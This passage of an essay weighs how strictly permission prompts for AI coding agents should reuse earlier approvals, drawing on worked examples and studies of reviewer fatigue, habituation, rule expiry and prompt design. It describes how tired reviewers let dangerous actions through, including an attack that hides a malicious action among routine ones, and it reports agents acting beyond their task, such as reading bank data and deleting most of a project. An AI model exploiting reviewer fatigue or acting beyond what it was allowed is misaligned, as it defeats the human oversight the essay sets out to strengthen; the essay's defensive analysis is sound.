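That calculation assumes that the developer answers every prompt correctly, however many there are. If a long run of prompts wears down their attention, a needless prompt wastes time and also makes them more likely to miss a dangerous action later.

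### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, an agent proposes 200 actions in a day. Earlier approvals cover 190 of them, and the developer would refuse the other 10 after understanding what they do.

- **Strict rule:** it recognises 40% of the covered actions and never reuses an approval wrongly. The developer gets prompts for 114 covered actions and all 10 uncovered ones, 124 in total.
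- **Looser rule:** it recognises 90% of the covered actions but wrongly passes one uncovered action. The developer gets prompts for 19 covered actions and 9 uncovered ones, 28 in total.

A developer who never made a mistake would be safer with the strict rule. But suppose the developer catches only half of the bad actions when there are 124 prompts, and 90% of them when there are 28. The average number that slip through is then:

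- strict rule: 10 × 0.5 = 5
- looser rule: 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9

To do as well as the looser rule, the strict rule needs a developer who catches 81% of the bad actions despite the 124 prompts, since 10 × (1 − 0.81) = 1.9. More generally, let u be the number of uncovered actions and w the number that the looser rule wrongly passes. If the developer catches a share d₁ of the bad actions under the strict rule and d₂ under the looser one, the looser rule lets fewer through when

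d₁ < (1 − w/u) × d₂.

A looser matching rule can be safer than a stricter one only if developers become less attentive as prompts increase.

One very damaging action can reverse the result. Suppose the action that the looser rule wrongly passes deletes the shop's live customer table, and does 50 times as much damage as each of the other nine. The expected damage is 50 × 0.5 + 9 × 0.5 = 29.5 under the strict rule, and 50 + 9 × 0.1 = 50.9 under the looser one. The strict rule leads to less expected damage whenever that action does more than 7.2 times as much damage as each of the others.

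If the looser rule had passed a minor action instead and prompted for the costly one, the expected damage would have been only 6.8. This suggests combining the rules. Suppose 10 of the covered actions are also deletions from the live database. The software could apply the strict rule to those deletions and the looser rule to everything else:

| Rule | Prompts | Bad actions that slip through | Expected damage |
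|---|---|---|---|
| Strict for everything | 124 | 5 | 29.5 |
| Looser for everything | 28 | 1.9 | 50.9 |
| Strict for database deletions, looser for the rest | 34 | 1 | 5.9 |

The last row assumes that six extra prompts don't noticeably tire the developer, and that the software can identify which actions delete data from the live database.

### What a high approval rate doesn't prove

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026, it was reporting 97%. Such high approval rates don't necessarily mean that almost nobody reads the prompts.

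But under the strict rule in the example, a developer who answered every prompt correctly would approve 114 of 124, or 92%. One who missed half of the bad actions would approve 96%. The approval rate mostly reflects how many prompts are needless, so it can't show whether a developer who gets mostly harmless requests is reading them carefully.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The higher rate suggests that users do read plans. But a plan is a draft, and developers may reject it to get a different design, whereas they rarely have a reason to refuse another test run.

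### Measuring detection against the number of prompts

The most direct evidence comes from the experiment in which Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same throughout. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, testers who saw the command late may have differed in other ways, such as approving everything quickly from the start.

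At these rates, 5% for the strict rule and 17% for the looser one, 9.5 of the 10 bad actions in the invented example get through under the strict rule and about 8.5 under the looser one. The looser rule still does better, but only slightly. With a reader this inattentive, the looser rule could wrongly pass seven of the ten and do about as well as the strict one.

Turan simulated a reviewer who answers the first C prompts perfectly, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further prompt, down to a minimum of 20%. With C = 25, asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous actions through. The best policy asked about 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Both rates are high partly because Turan chose hard cases.

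An attacker could exploit such a reviewer by burying one malicious action among routine ones. When the software required approval for 88% of routine actions, 50 of them were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. When it required approval for 26%, the attack only began to work at about 100. But Turan assumed the shape of the decline and didn't fit it to real people, so the simulation shows that fatigue could let an attack through, but not how quickly fatigue sets in.

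Fewer prompts may also not lead to better decisions. In August 2026, Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and purchases. It proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. One group decided on all 18. For another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left people to decide on the other ten, including all seven bad ones. The first group blocked 59.6% of the bad actions and the second 53.9%, so the shorter list didn't help. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and bad actions were far more common than in ordinary work.

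A third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Each person saw about 11 prompts, and the group blocked only about 40% of the bad actions. Of the 148 that went ahead, "allow" rules let through 15, and people approved the other 133 when prompted.

Participants who had written rules approved 67% of the bad actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this. They also saw only the actions their own rules sent back, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, an "ask" rule leaves the decision for later, and people don't always stick to what they said earlier. In 24 of 56 cases, participants approved a bad action they had previously said the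 assistant should never take.

Older research on warnings also suggests considering more than the number of prompts. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which Adrienne Porter Felt and others found that few people paid attention to or understood Android's permission screens. They also cite a 2010 study in which Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell found that people accept a consent dialog without much thought if it resembles ones they already know. But in a 2013 field study of browser warnings, Felt and Devdatta Akhawe found that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design.

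### What happens over months of work

*Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, combined interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, a figure the researchers think is probably too low. One interviewee said "I stopped caring" after enough similar requests.

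Repetition isn't the only thing that affects how carefully people read. Another interviewee said they read nothing when they had three hours left to deliver the work, and a looser matching rule wouldn't remove that deadline. A third had become more cautious after reading about agents that went wrong. All of these accounts come from volunteers describing their own behaviour.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead used records of 400 people who, over seven months in 2025, repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approvals of code written by people in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But the agents may have got better at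 writing code, which would justify more approvals and leave less to comment on. Reviewing code also takes longer than answering a permission prompt, so the rates may not apply to permission prompts.

Even an attentive person can miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the output but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects on some tasks than on others. The 90% detection rate in the invented example could therefore be too high even for a rested developer with few prompts.

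### When people turn the prompts off

A strict rule also loses its value if people stop using it. Zhong and colleagues identified automatic approval of everything as a cause in 80 of their 290 reports of file misuse, and uninformative prompts in 31. One uninformative prompt showed only `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever is in that script. In another report, a user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The reports don't show that the users would have refused the harmful action if asked.

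Anthropic's usage figures suggest that broad permissions are common. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts switched off. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that allows some shell commands. 5% allow every command, and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which can do practically anything. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are of all users or only of those with rules.

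Some of these people probably work in isolated environments, where skipping prompts can be reasonable. Elsewhere, a developer who switches the prompts off lets all ten bad actions through, which is worse than either rule in the example. A looser rule may therefore be safer than a strict one if it keeps people from switching the prompts off.

### Matching more strictly when the damage is harder to undo

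Whether to ask about a particular action depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the earlier approval doesn't cover it
- L, the damage if it runs anyway
- d, the chance that the person would catch the problem at a prompt
- k, the cost of the prompt, including the attention it takes from later ones

A prompt is worthwhile when p × d × L > k, where p is the chance of wrongful reuse, d is the share of problems the reader catches, L is the harm from the action, and k is the burden of a prompt. With Turan's harm of 50 for the worst actions, a burden of 1 for a prompt, and a reader who catches 90% of problems, the software should ask whenever the chance of wrongful reuse exceeds about 2%. For an action with a harm of 5, the threshold is about 22%. If the reader catches only 17% of problems, the threshold for the worst actions rises to about 12%. That higher threshold is a reason to add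 protection that doesn't rely on the reader, such as a sandbox or an outright ban, rather than to let those actions run.

Software can look for signs that d is falling. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether people spend less time on reviews while their approval rate stays the same, or spend no longer on complex actions than on simple ones. An employer could also plant an occasional fake dangerous request, as Anthropic did with its testers, and count how many people refuse it. This would measure d more directly, but it would add a few prompts for people to review.

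L depends largely on whether anyone can undo the action. Anthropic used a severity scale from 0 to 10 to grade past sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A similar scale could set how strict a match each action needs. For the shop, this might lead to the following rules:

| Action | If it goes wrong | When to reuse the approval |
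|---|---|---|
| Clear the build folder | Another build restores the files | Whatever the wording, if the effect diff shows that only generated files would disappear |
| Run the tests | Depends on what the test code does | Whatever the wording, inside a sandbox that can't reach customer data |
| Delete old drafts | Only a backup can restore them | Only for orders the developer has already agreed to delete |
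| Send an invoice | Nobody can recall it | Only for a retry with the same recipient and amount, and an idempotency key that prevents a second invoice |

Software should treat an action as irreversible when it can't determine whether the action is reversible. For example, a deleted file can look recoverable because the project has a version history, even though the file was never in it.

For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or an option to undo the action afterwards. The user is then notified rather than interrupted. This works for moving files into an archive folder, but a countdown on an invoice would not protect a developer who was at lunch.

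*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts state whether an action can be rolled back and how, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when it can't. In its survey, 76.6% of respondents said they already check more carefully when a request is to write, delete or gain wider powers. Software that prompts only for such requests would interrupt people when they are most willing to look closely.

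### Letting saved approvals expire

Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and that nothing in current products systematically narrows it again. In Claude Code, approval to edit files ends with the session. But "don't ask again" for a shell command is saved in the project's settings and applies to every later session there, according to Anthropic's documentation. A developer who allowed `npm test *` in spring may have forgotten it by autumn, when the tests do something different.

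If every saved rule expired after a month, a developer with 30 rules would get about one extra prompt a day. The software could avoid most of these prompts by letting only unused rules expire. That would remove forgotten permissions without interrupting routine work, but the rules that agents use most would never come up for review.

For those, the software could occasionally ask the developer to renew the rule and list what it has allowed since the last renewal. Without the list, the developer would tend to click through the request without reviewing the rule. If `npm test *` had allowed 212 commands, three of which overwrote stored test results, the developer could keep the rule for ordinary test runs and require a prompt for commands that overwrite results.

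### Showing what a saved rule would allow

Claude Code already offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow. Yan suggests showing people who are choosing between "allow", "ask" and "never" a preview of typical actions and an estimate of how often "ask" would interrupt them. A preview for `npm test *` should also include the most harmful command the software can find that the rule would allow, because typical examples would make almost any rule look safe.

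A permission prompt can offer narrower choices, such as allowing only this exact command, this folder or this recipient. ConLeash's 16 participants chose standing permissions more often when they could limit them like this. Yan suggests that after several approvals for the same recipient, the software could propose a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new ones. Since repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, the developer should have to confirm the rule before it takes effect.

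In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, fuller prompts more than halved unsafe approvals but took 33.2 seconds to answer instead of 16.3. Participants also rated them as more demanding, at 43 rather than 27 on a 100-point workload scale.

At those speeds, 124 short prompts would take about 34 minutes and 28 fuller ones about 15, so the looser rule leaves enough time to explain each remaining request properly. Fuller versions of all 124 prompts would take about 69 minutes, and the volunteers in the experiment had only 12 decisions to make.
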